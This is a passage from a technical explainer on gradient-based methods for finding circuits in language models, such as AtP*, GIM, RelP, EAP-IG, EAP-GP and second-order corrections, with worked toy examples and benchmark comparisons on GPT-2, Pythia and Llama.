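$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big| \hat{I}_\ell \big| .$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example above passes through one of them. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00, and dropping any of the ten unrelated layers leaves the faulty total of 0.0025. The score is $(1.00 + 10 \times 0.0025)/11 \approx 0.093$. This is nearly twice the true effect, but it ranks the component high enough for an exact test. A component that acts only through the direct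 path keeps its original score.

Kramár and colleagues looked for signs of cancellation in the three neurons whose ranks GradDrop improved most. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its low score must have another cause, perhaps two indirect paths that cancelled.

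For edges, they recommend the softmax repair but not GradDrop. If a node's effects cancel, the opposing effects appear separately on the edges leaving it, so GradDrop's extra backward passes help less. They also suggest recomputing the activation function inside an MLP, which can saturate just as attention does. The softmax repair takes more computation for edges than for nodes because each edge into a query or key changes the attention weights differently. On a 20-token prompt, scoring those edges takes about ten times as many multiplications as in plain EAP. They calculated the computation required for edges but ran their experiments only on nodes.

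### How many forward passes AtP\* saves

The experiments used four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues scored attention nodes (each head's query, key, value and output) separately from individual MLP neurons, and counted the same component at different token positions as separate nodes. The metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token. One pair of prompts asked for the country of Barcelona or Beijing, another used IOI sentences, and a third used two unrelated pieces of text.

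They measured the total compute, in forward passes, that each method needs to find the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects. A method first computes its estimates, and the experimenter then patches nodes exactly, starting from the highest estimate, until all of the true top $K$ have been found. A perfect ranking would need $K$ passes, and each node that a method wrongly ranks low adds many more.

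Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than any of the gradient-free alternatives. One of these patched nodes in random order, another patched random subsets and compared the average effect with and without each node, and others patched blocks of nodes and then searched the blocks with the largest effects. AtP\* needed even fewer passes. For attention nodes, most of the improvement came from the softmax fix, while GradDrop improved the ranks of some of the neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked worst.

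GradDrop doesn't always justify its extra computation. It adds $L$ backward passes, or the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ if the program reuses intermediate results. It also recovers few components, and missed components were much less of a problem for AtP\* when it had to find only 90% of the top nodes. Cancellation depends on the particular prompts, so GradDrop also helps less when results are averaged over many prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for single pairs, the softmax correction alone for attention nodes over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs.

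Gradient methods were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated texts, so their success does not depend on closely matched prompts. But AtP\* did notably worse on IOI in the denoising direction, and the researchers had no satisfactory explanation.

These results apply most directly to a search that ends with exact patching, because the experiment measured how well each method ranked the nodes, not how accurately it estimated their effects. EAP usually builds its circuit directly from the scores without checking them by exact patching, so a falsely high score adds a useless edge to the circuit.

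### GIM and attention that repairs itself

Even an exact patch can miss an important attention score. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values it copies from them are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If a patch removes the first token's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the patch removes both scores. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Recomputing the softmax, as AtP\* does, won't help, because the true effect of removing either score alone is zero.

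They also proved that the gradient becomes small in this situation. Let $s_j$ be the weight on token $j$, $r_j$ its score before the softmax, and $g_j$ the derivative of the output with respect to $s_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial r_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k \,(g_j - g_k) .$$

Each term contains a difference between two tokens' contributions. If all the tokens with substantial weight contribute equally, the differences between them are zero, and the remaining terms are small because their weights $s_k$ are small. A ranking by isolated effects could therefore discard the edges behind both scores. A circuit test corrupts everything outside the circuit at once, so it would then remove the behaviour.

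GIM, short for Gradient Interaction Modifications, uses the ordinary forward pass but changes the backward pass in three places. At the softmax, it recomputes the weights at a temperature of 2, halving all the scores before applying the softmax, which flattens the distribution. For example, with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and contributions of 1, 1 and 0, the formula gives a gradient of $0.49 \times 0.02 = 0.0098$ for the first score. At temperature 2, the weights become 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the formula gives 0.042. A full derivative at that temperature would include another factor of one half, giving 0.021, still about twice the original.

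The higher temperature also reduces ordinary saturation. In the example with a gap of 8, the predicted drop rises from 0.005 to 0.28, or 0.14 with the extra factor. Both are still far below the true drop of 0.999, which AtP\* computes exactly.

Layer normalisation compensates in a similar way. Removing one component's output shrinks the total, and the normalisation then enlarges what remains. GIM's second change is to hold the normalisation's divisor at its clean value during the backward pass, so the scores leave out this compensation.

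A fixed divisor can make an estimate more or less accurate, depending on the size of the patch. Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model that only rescales a vector to length 1. If the patch turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, the fixed divisor predicts the right output, while the ordinary gradient predicts $(1, 1)$. If the patch only shrinks the vector to $(0.9, 0)$, the true output stays at $(1, 0)$. The ordinary gradient predicts this correctly, while the fixed divisor predicts $(0.9, 0)$. In general, fixing the divisor helps when the vector turns by more than 60 degrees and often hurts otherwise. A single edge usually changes the residual stream only slightly, so GIM may well estimate the edge's isolated effect less accurately.

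The third change is to halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues give the example of a query $4X$ and a key $5X$, whose product is $20X^2$. At $X = 3$ the product is 180 and its slope is 120. Replacing $X$ with 0 lowers the product by 180, but the linear estimate of the drop is $3 \times 120 = 360$. Halving the gradient gives the correct value, 180.

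This correction depends on the replacement value being zero. If the corrupted prompt gives $X = 2$ instead, the product falls to 80, a drop of 100. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 120, and the halved one gives 60. In this example, halving gives the closer estimate only if the corrupted value is below 1.5, half the clean value. EAP replaces activations with corrupted ones, which are often close to the clean ones. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is also too crude when a component affects the query much more than the key.

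Self-repair was common in the models tested. Among the most influential attention weights, every input had cases in which at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal contributions. The average number of cases per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together had a consistently larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, and the gradient at temperature 2 matched the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

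EAP with GIM's gradients also beat plain EAP on every task of a shared benchmark, although nobody has isolated which change was responsible. Edin and colleagues removed the changes one at a time only in an experiment that needed less compute, which scored the tokens of an input instead of the model's edges. For Gemma-2 2B on yes/no questions, they measured how far the output fell as they removed the highest-scoring tokens. The full method scored 0.59, compared with 0.37 without the fixed divisor, 0.09 without the halving and 0.53 without the softmax temperature change. The temperature change, which GIM introduced, contributed least there, and some other models scored better without it. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature of 2 by trial on two datasets. They also assumed that a patch always changes all the competing scores together, an assumption they call naive.

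### RelP and relevance rules

Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced, keeps the form of the attribution patching score but replaces the gradient. The replacement comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining the decisions of neural networks. That method starts with the output and divides it among the components of the layer before, then repeats this layer by layer, using rules designed to keep the total constant. The rules yield a coefficient $\rho$ for each activation, and the score of a node $u$ is

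$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \rho_u .$$

Like attribution patching, RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass. One can implement most of the rules by treating part of an operation as a constant during backpropagation.

RelP's rule for activation functions shows how its coefficients differ from gradients. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs, multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ that rises from 0 to 1. RelP fixes this factor at its clean value, so the coefficient is the function's output divided by its input. At $x = -1$, the slope of GELU is −0.083. If a patch raises the input to 2, the output rises by 2.11, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.25. RelP's coefficient is 0.159, which predicts a rise of 0.48. This has the right sign but is still much too small.

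Like the halving rule, this one is exact when the replacement value is zero, because GELU of zero is zero. For small changes the gradient is more accurate. If the input falls from 2 to 1.5, the output drops by 0.555. The gradient predicts a drop of 0.543, while RelP predicts 0.489.

Relevance propagation also has a rule for attention, which treats the attention weights as constants. Jafari and colleagues list this rule but did not use it in their experiments. Applied to EAP, it would give a score of zero to every edge into a query or key, because those inputs affect the output only through the attention weights. On IOI, this would include the edges from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' queries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does fix the attention weights in its version of RelP, which it uses to score neurons.

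| Method | Attention softmax | Normalisation | MLP activation function | Products of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient |
| AtP\* on nodes | Exact for patched queries and keys | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient |
| GIM | Gradient at temperature 2 | Fixed divisor | Gradient | Halved in attention and MLP gates |
| RelP, 2025 experiments | Gradient | Fixed divisor | Output divided by input | Halved in MLP gates |
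| RelP, 2026 neuron circuits | Fixed weights | Fixed divisor | Output divided by input | Halved in MLP gates |

The gates in the last column occur in newer models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whose MLPs multiply two transformed copies of their input. GPT-2 and Pythia do not have these gates.

Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names swap roles. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. Each cell below gives the correlation with exact patching for attribution patching, then for RelP, rounded to two decimals.

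| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.51, 0.97 | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.72, 0.98 | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 |
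| Qwen2 7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Gemma2 2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 |

RelP improved the correlation in every case except the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. The largest gains were in MLP outputs, including the first MLP of GPT-2 small, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. Attention outputs had less room for improvement in most models. Qwen2 7B, the largest model, had the lowest correlations even with RelP, so good results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. The experiment patched nodes and residual streams on a single task, so it does not measure how much RelP improves individual edge scores.

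### Circuits of individual neurons

A neuron here is one of the thousands of hidden units in an MLP. The MLP multiplies these units by a matrix to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. Many researchers had considered single neurons too hard to interpret and too numerous for a small circuit, so they turned to sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

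Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the coordinates of the MLP's output after the matrix multiplication as units. They tested both choices of unit on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In a typical pair, the clean input begins "The secretaries near the cars" and the corrupted input has "secretary" instead of "secretaries". The metric was the logit difference between the singular and plural forms of the verb. They scored nodes on 300 pairs for each of four sentence types, kept the highest-scoring nodes, and replaced all the others with their mean activations on 40 new pairs.

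With integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points and took ten backward passes, circuits of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With RelP, which took one backward pass, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them destroyed nearly all of the behaviour. These circuits were as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token position. But the attention heads kept running, so the 200 neurons are only the MLP part of a circuit.

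A circuit needs many more parts once it includes the edges between neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible edges, and removed the edges with the lowest scores. To measure only the direct connection between two neurons, they blocked gradients through the MLPs in between. RelP then exceeded 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, which is still far too many for a person to read. It did better than both integrated gradients and RelP without the blocking.

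They also traced circuits without a corrupted prompt, by multiplying each neuron's activation by its RelP coefficient. This is equivalent to replacing the activation with zero, the case in which RelP's rules are exact for the operations they cover. They proved that the scores add up only with the halving rule. With the activation factor fixed, doubling the input of a gated MLP quadruples its output, so the gradient multiplied by the input gives twice the output, and halving corrects this.

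In a case study, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed most meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see how the answer changed. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Every group except "state" changed the top answer when scaled. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. These interventions ran on the original model, so what they show about the neurons does not depend on RelP's approximations.

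The circuits found still depend on the scoring method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied RelP and EAP-IG, the version of EAP that uses integrated gradients, to six tasks and five models. On the same example, the two methods' scores for heads and MLPs had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Neuron circuits also varied from one example to the next. Under RelP, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only 4.5% of an example's circuit, compared with 78.4% for heads and MLPs. Removing the recurring neurons still damaged performance on the task, far more than removing another task's neurons did. The agreement sentences that Arora and colleagues used follow fixed templates, with each word in the same position and role, which may help explain why one set of 200 neurons was enough for all the sentences of a type.

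## Averaging gradients between the corrupted and clean inputs

GIM and RelP change the backward pass but still run it on the clean prompt. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the ordinary backward pass but runs it at several inputs between the corrupted and clean ones. Averaging the gradients reveals edges that seem unimportant only because the metric is flat at the clean input. It also lets researchers use KL divergence as the metric, which isn't possible with plain EAP.

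### Why the gradient can vanish

EAP takes its gradient in the clean run, where nothing has changed yet, so the altered model's output distribution $Q$ equals the intact model's distribution $P$. With $\ell_t$ for the logit of token $t$ in the altered model, the derivative of the KL divergence is

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{\partial \ell_t} = Q(t) - P(t),$$

which is zero for every token. Backpropagation starts from these zeros, so every gradient further back is zero too, and all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small score 0. Patching an edge does raise the divergence, but for small changes the rise is proportional to the square of the change, and a first-order estimate leaves out squares.

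$Q$ and $P$ differ at an input partway between the clean and corrupted ones. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1 on the clean prompt, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a blend of the two prompts. The derivatives with respect to the two logits are then −0.3 and 0.3, so backpropagation can pass a nonzero gradient to earlier nodes.

Task metrics such as the logit difference have a milder form of the problem. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, a single gradient underestimates a causally important edge if the loss is locally flat at the clean input. For the saturated attention head in the previous section, the clean gradient predicted that the attention weight would fall by 0.005, but it actually fell by 0.999. If the gap between the head's two scores moves evenly from 8 to −8 along the path, the average slope at the five points that EAP-IG samples is 0.059. Multiplying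 this slope by the gap's total change of 16 gives a predicted fall of 0.95.

### The EAP-IG score

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to measure how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or a token, contributes to a network's output. A feature that matters can have a zero gradient at a given input. But if the feature makes the output differ between that input and some baseline, its gradient must be non-zero somewhere on the straight line between the two. Hanna and colleagues noticed that EAP's formula is essentially the same as an older method of scoring input tokens that had this zero-gradient problem, so they could use integrated gradients to address it in EAP too.

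Let $e$ and $e'$ be the token embeddings of the clean and the corrupted prompt. The EAP-IG score of an edge is

$$s^{\mathrm{IG}}_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')} .$$

The first factor is the same as in EAP, but the gradient is averaged over $m$ inputs instead of taken only at the clean input. With $m = 5$, the procedure is as follows.

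1. Run the corrupted prompt and the clean prompt, and store the difference between the two outputs of every node.
2. Mix the two sets of embeddings, with 20% of the clean one and 80% of the corrupted one.
3. Run the model on the mixture, backpropagate the metric, and add the gradient at every receiving input to a running total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean embeddings.
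5. Divide the totals by 5 and multiply them by the differences from step 1, as in EAP.

The clean and corrupted IOI prompts differ only at the second "John", which becomes "Sally" in the corrupted version. The first mixture has ordinary embeddings everywhere except at that position, where the vector is one fifth "John" and four fifths "Sally". No token has this embedding, so the gradients come partly from inputs that did not occur in training.

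The last mixture is the clean prompt, so a program can reuse the clean run. EAP-IG then takes six forward passes and five backward passes, compared with two and one for EAP. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, EAP-IG takes four times as much as EAP. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured about this ratio on IOI in GPT-2 small, with 49.7 seconds for EAP-IG and 12.6 for EAP. If the metric is KL divergence, the last backward pass is unnecessary because the gradient at the clean input is zero.

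Five steps is few compared with the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended to bring the sum within 5% of the true integral. Hanna and colleagues tried values from 2 to 50 on IOI, Greater-Than and Gender-Bias (a task about stereotyped professions). With two steps, the circuit for Greater-Than was unfaithful, but from three steps upward faithfulness was high and changed little. They chose five to leave a margin. They suggest that so few are enough because a clean and a corrupted prompt are probably much closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline, and because finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral.

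### The toy network with an average gradient

The toy network from the previous sections had the metric $M = 3u + x^2$ with $x = u + w$. EAP used the slope of $x^2$ at the clean value $x = 3$, which is 6. If both sources instead move together in a straight line from their corrupted values to their clean ones, $x$ rises from 1.5 to 3 and the slope $2x$ rises from 3 to 6, averaging 4.5. The direct edge keeps its score of −3 because its slope is constant. The other two edges score as follows.

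| Edge | EAP | EAP-IG, exact average | EAP-IG, five points | Isolated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u \to x$ | −6 | −4.5 | −4.8 | −5 |
| $w \to x$ | −3 | −2.25 | −2.4 | −2.75 |
| Sum | −9 | −6.75 | −7.2 | −7.75 |

With the exact average, neither score matches the effect of corrupting that edge alone, but the two add up to −6.75, the effect of corrupting both edges together. EAP-IG measures gradients in runs where every source has moved part of the way, so the scores split the joint effect between the edges. That may be an advantage, since a circuit test also corrupts many edges at once.

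The five-point sum overshoots because it samples the clean end but not the corrupted one. Its points are $x$ = 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.7 and 3.0, and the average slope over them is 4.8. In this network the sum with $m$ points gives $4.5 + 1.5/m$, so plain EAP, which uses one point, gives 6.

Other researchers sample the path differently. Li and Subramani write the sum from $k = 0$ to $m - 1$, which includes the corrupted end instead of the clean one and would give 4.2 here. With a single step, this sum uses the gradient at the corrupted input and no longer matches EAP. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoint of each interval, which gives exactly 4.5 in the toy network. In general, the midpoint error shrinks as $1/m^2$ and the endpoint error as $1/m$, for the same amount of computation. A more accurate integral does not always bring the scores closer to the isolated effects.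 In the toy network, the cruder estimate of −4.8 is closer to the isolated effect of −5 than the exact −4.5 is.

The scores add up exactly because the toy network is simple. Its two edges into $x$ are parallel, whereas in a deep network an effect passes through several edges in turn, so summing over all edges would count it several times. Both sources also change at a constant rate. Arora and colleagues point out that EAP-IG averages the gradient and then multiplies it by the node's total change, which is a reasonable approximation only if the node's output changes by about the same amount at each step.

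The error appears in a simple example where an embedding $e$ runs from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one, a node outputs $y = e^2$, and the metric is $M = y^2$. Corrupting $y$ lowers $M$ from 1 to 0. The gradient of $M$ with respect to $y$ is $2y = 2e^2$, and its exact average over the path is 2/3. EAP-IG therefore predicts a drop of 0.88 with five steps and approaches 0.67, not 1, as the number of steps grows. EAP uses the slope of 2 at the clean end and predicts a drop of 2. EAP-IG's error arises because the node's output changes fastest near the clean end, where the gradient is largest, but the average gives every step equal weight. Conductance, a method from 2019, multiplies each gradient by the node's change during that step, so its prediction approaches the correct drop of 1 as the number of steps grows. Arora and colleagues regret that recent benchmarks omit conductance.

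### Interpolating inputs or activations

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) instead applies integrated gradients inside the model. The method leaves the prompt clean and moves a node's activation from its corrupted to its clean value, measuring the gradient at each point. Everything before the node stays clean, and the model recomputes everything after it.

In the toy network, moving $u$ alone takes $x$ from 2 to 3, which gives an average slope of 5 and a score of −5 for $u \to x$. Moving $w$ alone gives an average slope of 5.5 and a score of −2.75. Both scores equal the isolated effects, so the two kinds of interpolation estimate different things. The difference is less clear in practice, because programs save time by moving all the nodes of a sublayer in one run. If $u$ and $w$ were two heads in the same layer, they would move together, and the average slope would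 be 4.5 again.

When one node feeds into another, interpolating their activations requires separate runs. Interpolating both in one run would alter the later node's inputs while also changing its own activation. The number of runs therefore grows with the model's depth. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of passes for $Z$ steps and $L$ layers as proportional to $Z$ for interpolating inputs and $Z \cdot L$ for interpolating activations. GPT-2 small has an embedding, 12 blocks of attention heads and 12 MLPs, so interpolating activations with five steps for each would take 125 forward and backward passes, compared with five for interpolating inputs.

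Marks and colleagues accepted this because they worked with Pythia 70M, a very small model. Their nodes were sparse autoencoder features and the autoencoders' reconstruction errors, and they used ten steps. The ordinary first-order estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients improved it considerably. They used integrated gradients only for nodes, and used gradients from the clean run for the edges between features.

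Hanna and colleagues adapted the method to edges between heads and MLPs, and the circuits it found were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG. They also tested a third version, found in the code of the AutoCircuit library, that moves every node in the model at once. This saves the extra passes but lets the corruption accumulate from layer to layer, and EAP-IG did better on every task except IOI. Interpolating the inputs takes less compute and did best on average in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, so "EAP-IG" usually refers to the version that interpolates inputs.

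### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues judged each method by the faithfulness of its circuits. They used GPT-2 small and six tasks, each with 190 to 2,000 prompt pairs.

| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Metric on clean and corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Sentence about Mary and John, ending "John gave a bottle of milk to" | Third name replaces the second "John" | 3.80, 0.03 |
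| Gender-Bias | "The nurse said that" | "man" replaces "nurse" | 0.88, −3.22 |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | First year ends in 01 | 0.81, −0.46 |
| Capital–Country | "Tirana, the capital of" | Another capital | 6.12, −6.72 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "key" replaces "keys" | 0.16, −0.16 |
| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other" | Item from another category | 0.21, −0.07 |

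The metric is the logit difference for IOI, Gender-Bias and Capital–Country, and the probability difference for the other tasks. In Hypernymy, the model must name the category, such as "gems" or "gemstones". GPT-2 small performs poorly on this task, so the researchers kept only the 198 prompts on which its probability difference was at least 0.1.

They scored every edge with EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching. For EAP-IG and exact patching, they used KL divergence as a second metric. From each set of scores they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges with a greedy search, or up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful. They then deleted every node that no longer had a connection from the input or to the output. They were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

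EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, but the gap varied widely. It was about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than and at least 0.2 at every circuit size on Capital–Country. On Gender-Bias, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits exceeded 0.8, and exact patching was better only for circuits of up to 500 edges.

On subject–verb agreement, EAP failed completely until the circuit had 1,000 edges. It gave too low a score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which is essential for a faithful circuit on this task. Every other method gave this edge a high score. Marks and colleagues and Nanda had also found first-order estimates poor at this MLP. EAP also selected many heads without selecting any edge into them. Such a head receives only corrupted input, so the clean-up step removes it, along with its outgoing edges. After this step, nothing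 remained of EAP's circuits at 100 and 200 edges.

Both gradient methods fell furthest behind exact patching on IOI. With the logit difference as the metric, circuits from exact scores quickly passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off near 0.6. Averaging the gradient did not help here, so flatness at the clean input cannot fully explain the gap. Exact patching lost this lead when it used KL divergence.

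On Hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, EAP reached about half that, and neither version of exact patching did as well as EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues warn, however, that EAP-IG may have reached a high score by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

They repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, with 100 examples per task and without exact patching, which would have taken too long. EAP-IG did better wherever they could see a difference. EAP no longer failed outright on subject–verb agreement, although they did not test the smallest circuits in these models. Measuring faithfulness took longer than scoring the edges.

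### Better circuits without smaller errors

Hanna and colleagues compared the estimates with exact scores for every edge and found mixed evidence for the obvious explanation, that EAP-IG estimates the isolated effects more accurately. EAP-IG's errors were usually slightly smaller than EAP's, but not on every task, and the difference was tiny compared with the errors.

EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. The Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line relates two sets of scores. But EAP ordered the edges better overall, as measured by the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of edges two rankings put in the same order.

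These results are compatible because the two correlations depend on different edges. A few edges with very large effects can dominate the Pearson correlation. The Kendall correlation weights every pair of edges equally, and most edges have little effect. If 500 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges are important, about 97% of all pairs contain none of them. EAP can therefore have a higher Kendall correlation by ranking the unimportant edges slightly better.

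Hanna and colleagues then compared the highest-ranked edges from each method. EAP-IG shared more edges with exact patching than EAP did among the top 50 or so, but generally not in longer lists. They conclude that EAP-IG succeeds because it correctly scores the few critical edges, such as the one into the first MLP. Another possible reason, which the toy network illustrates but they did not test, is that EAP-IG's scores reflect what happens when many sources change together. Its circuits could therefore be more faithful even if it doesn't estimate the isolated effect of each edge more accurately.

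Averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs, as Nanda suggested, may give most of the improvement without sampling a path between them. EAP-IG beat this baseline only on subject–verb agreement. In the toy network the two gradients are 6 and 3, so their average is exactly 4.5, which is more accurate than the five-point sum. The baseline requires only two forward and two backward passes. EAP-IG with two steps, which samples the halfway point and the clean end, did worse than the baseline, so including the corrupted end seems important when there are so few points.

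### EAP-GP and adaptive paths

Even on a straight path, most of the steps can fall where the gradient is almost zero. Suppose the gap between the two attention scores runs from 20 to −20 instead of from 8 to −8. The attention weight still falls by almost exactly 1, but nearly all of the change happens when the gap is near zero. The five samples, at gaps of −12, −4, 4, 12 and 20, give an estimated fall of only 0.28. Zhang and colleagues examined an edge on IOI and found the gradient close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path, which they call saturation regions.

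Their method, EAP-GP (edge attribution patching with GradPath), lets the model's own gradients determine the path. It starts at the clean value, $\gamma_0$, and moves in whichever direction brings the model's output closest to its corrupted output most quickly. With $G(\gamma)$ for the output at a point on the path and $G'$ for the corrupted output, each step is

$$g_j = \frac{\partial \, \| G(\gamma_j) - G' \|^2}{\partial \gamma_j}, \qquad \gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|} .$$

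Dividing by the length of $g_j$ keeps the path moving even where the gradient is small. After five steps, EAP-GP averages the gradients of the metric along the path and multiplies the average by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, as EAP-IG does.

This loses some of the mathematical justification for integrated gradients. On a curved path, each gradient should be multiplied by the movement in its own step, but EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference. The update rule also gives every step a length of 1 and doesn't ensure that the path ends at the corrupted value, although Zhang and colleagues define it as ending there. EAP-GP is therefore best judged by the circuits it finds.

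On IOI in GPT-2 small, with 97.5% of the edges removed (leaving about 812), faithfulness was 0.80 for EAP-GP, 0.62 for EAP-IG and 0.57 for EAP. Zhang and colleagues highlight this gain of nearly 18 percentage points over EAP-IG, which had levelled off on this task. On subject–verb agreement, the gain reached 23 points for smaller circuits. They tested seven circuit sizes on each of the same six tasks, and EAP-GP scored higher than EAP-IG in 34 of the 42 comparisons. EAP-IG scored higher in four of the seven comparisons on Greater-Than, where both methods were close to 1 for most sizes, and in two on IOI.

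The advantage on IOI was much smaller in GPT-2 XL, where it never exceeded three points and EAP-IG was ahead at two circuit sizes. On Hypernymy it still reached 14 points. Some results for the older methods also differ from earlier findings. EAP reached 0.76 on subject–verb agreement with about 812 edges, a size at which Hanna and colleagues had found it completely unfaithful. Gains of a few points are therefore hard to interpret across papers.

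Four or five steps were enough for EAP-GP to find faithful circuits on IOI and Gender-Bias, and using more than five sometimes reduced faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the path begins to oscillate near the corrupted input, which adds noise to the average.

Each step needs an extra forward and backward pass to find the next point, so *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding and testing circuits, says the method takes roughly twice as much compute as EAP-IG with the same number of steps. Zhang and colleagues measured a larger difference on IOI, where the method took 232.5 seconds and EAP-IG took 49.7. *CircuitKIT* includes both methods and recommends EAP-IG as the default.

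## Detecting and correcting the remaining score errors

GIM, RelP and EAP-IG recompute every score, but none shows which scores are still wrong. Exact patching would, but it takes a forward pass per edge. Researchers have since found ways to estimate the error with less compute, from the curvature of the metric or from a small sample of exact measurements, and to test statistically whether a ranking has missed any large effects. Most of this work is on heads, neurons or whole layers, but the formulas apply equally to edges.

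### The first term that EAP leaves out

EAP assumes that the gradient keeps its clean value $g$ all the way to the corrupted input. Suppose instead that it changes at a constant rate as the input moves by $\delta$. The rates form a matrix $H$, the Hessian, whose entries are the second derivatives of the metric. The gradient then ends at $g + H\delta$ and averages $g + \tfrac{1}{2}H\delta$ over the path. Multiplying this average by $\delta$ gives the EAP score plus a correction. A remainder $\Phi$ covers any change in $H$ itself:

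$$\Delta = g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026), Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang propose adding the middle term to the score. If $H$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance along the path, the remainder is at most $L\|\delta\|^3/6$. The corrected score is therefore very accurate for small changes but may be poor for large ones.

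In the toy network, $M = 3u + x^2$ and the second derivative with respect to $x$ is 2. The change along $u \to x$ is −1, so the correction is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1)^2 \times 2 = 1$. For $w \to x$ it is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times (-0.5)^2 \times 2 = 0.25$.

| Edge | EAP score | Correction | Corrected score | Exact effect | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u \to x$ | −6 | 1 | −5 | −5 | 0.17 |
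| $w \to x$ | −3 | 0.25 | −2.75 | −2.75 | 0.08 |
| $u \to$ output | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The corrected scores are exact because a square has no third derivative. The last column expresses the correction as a fraction of the original score $s$:

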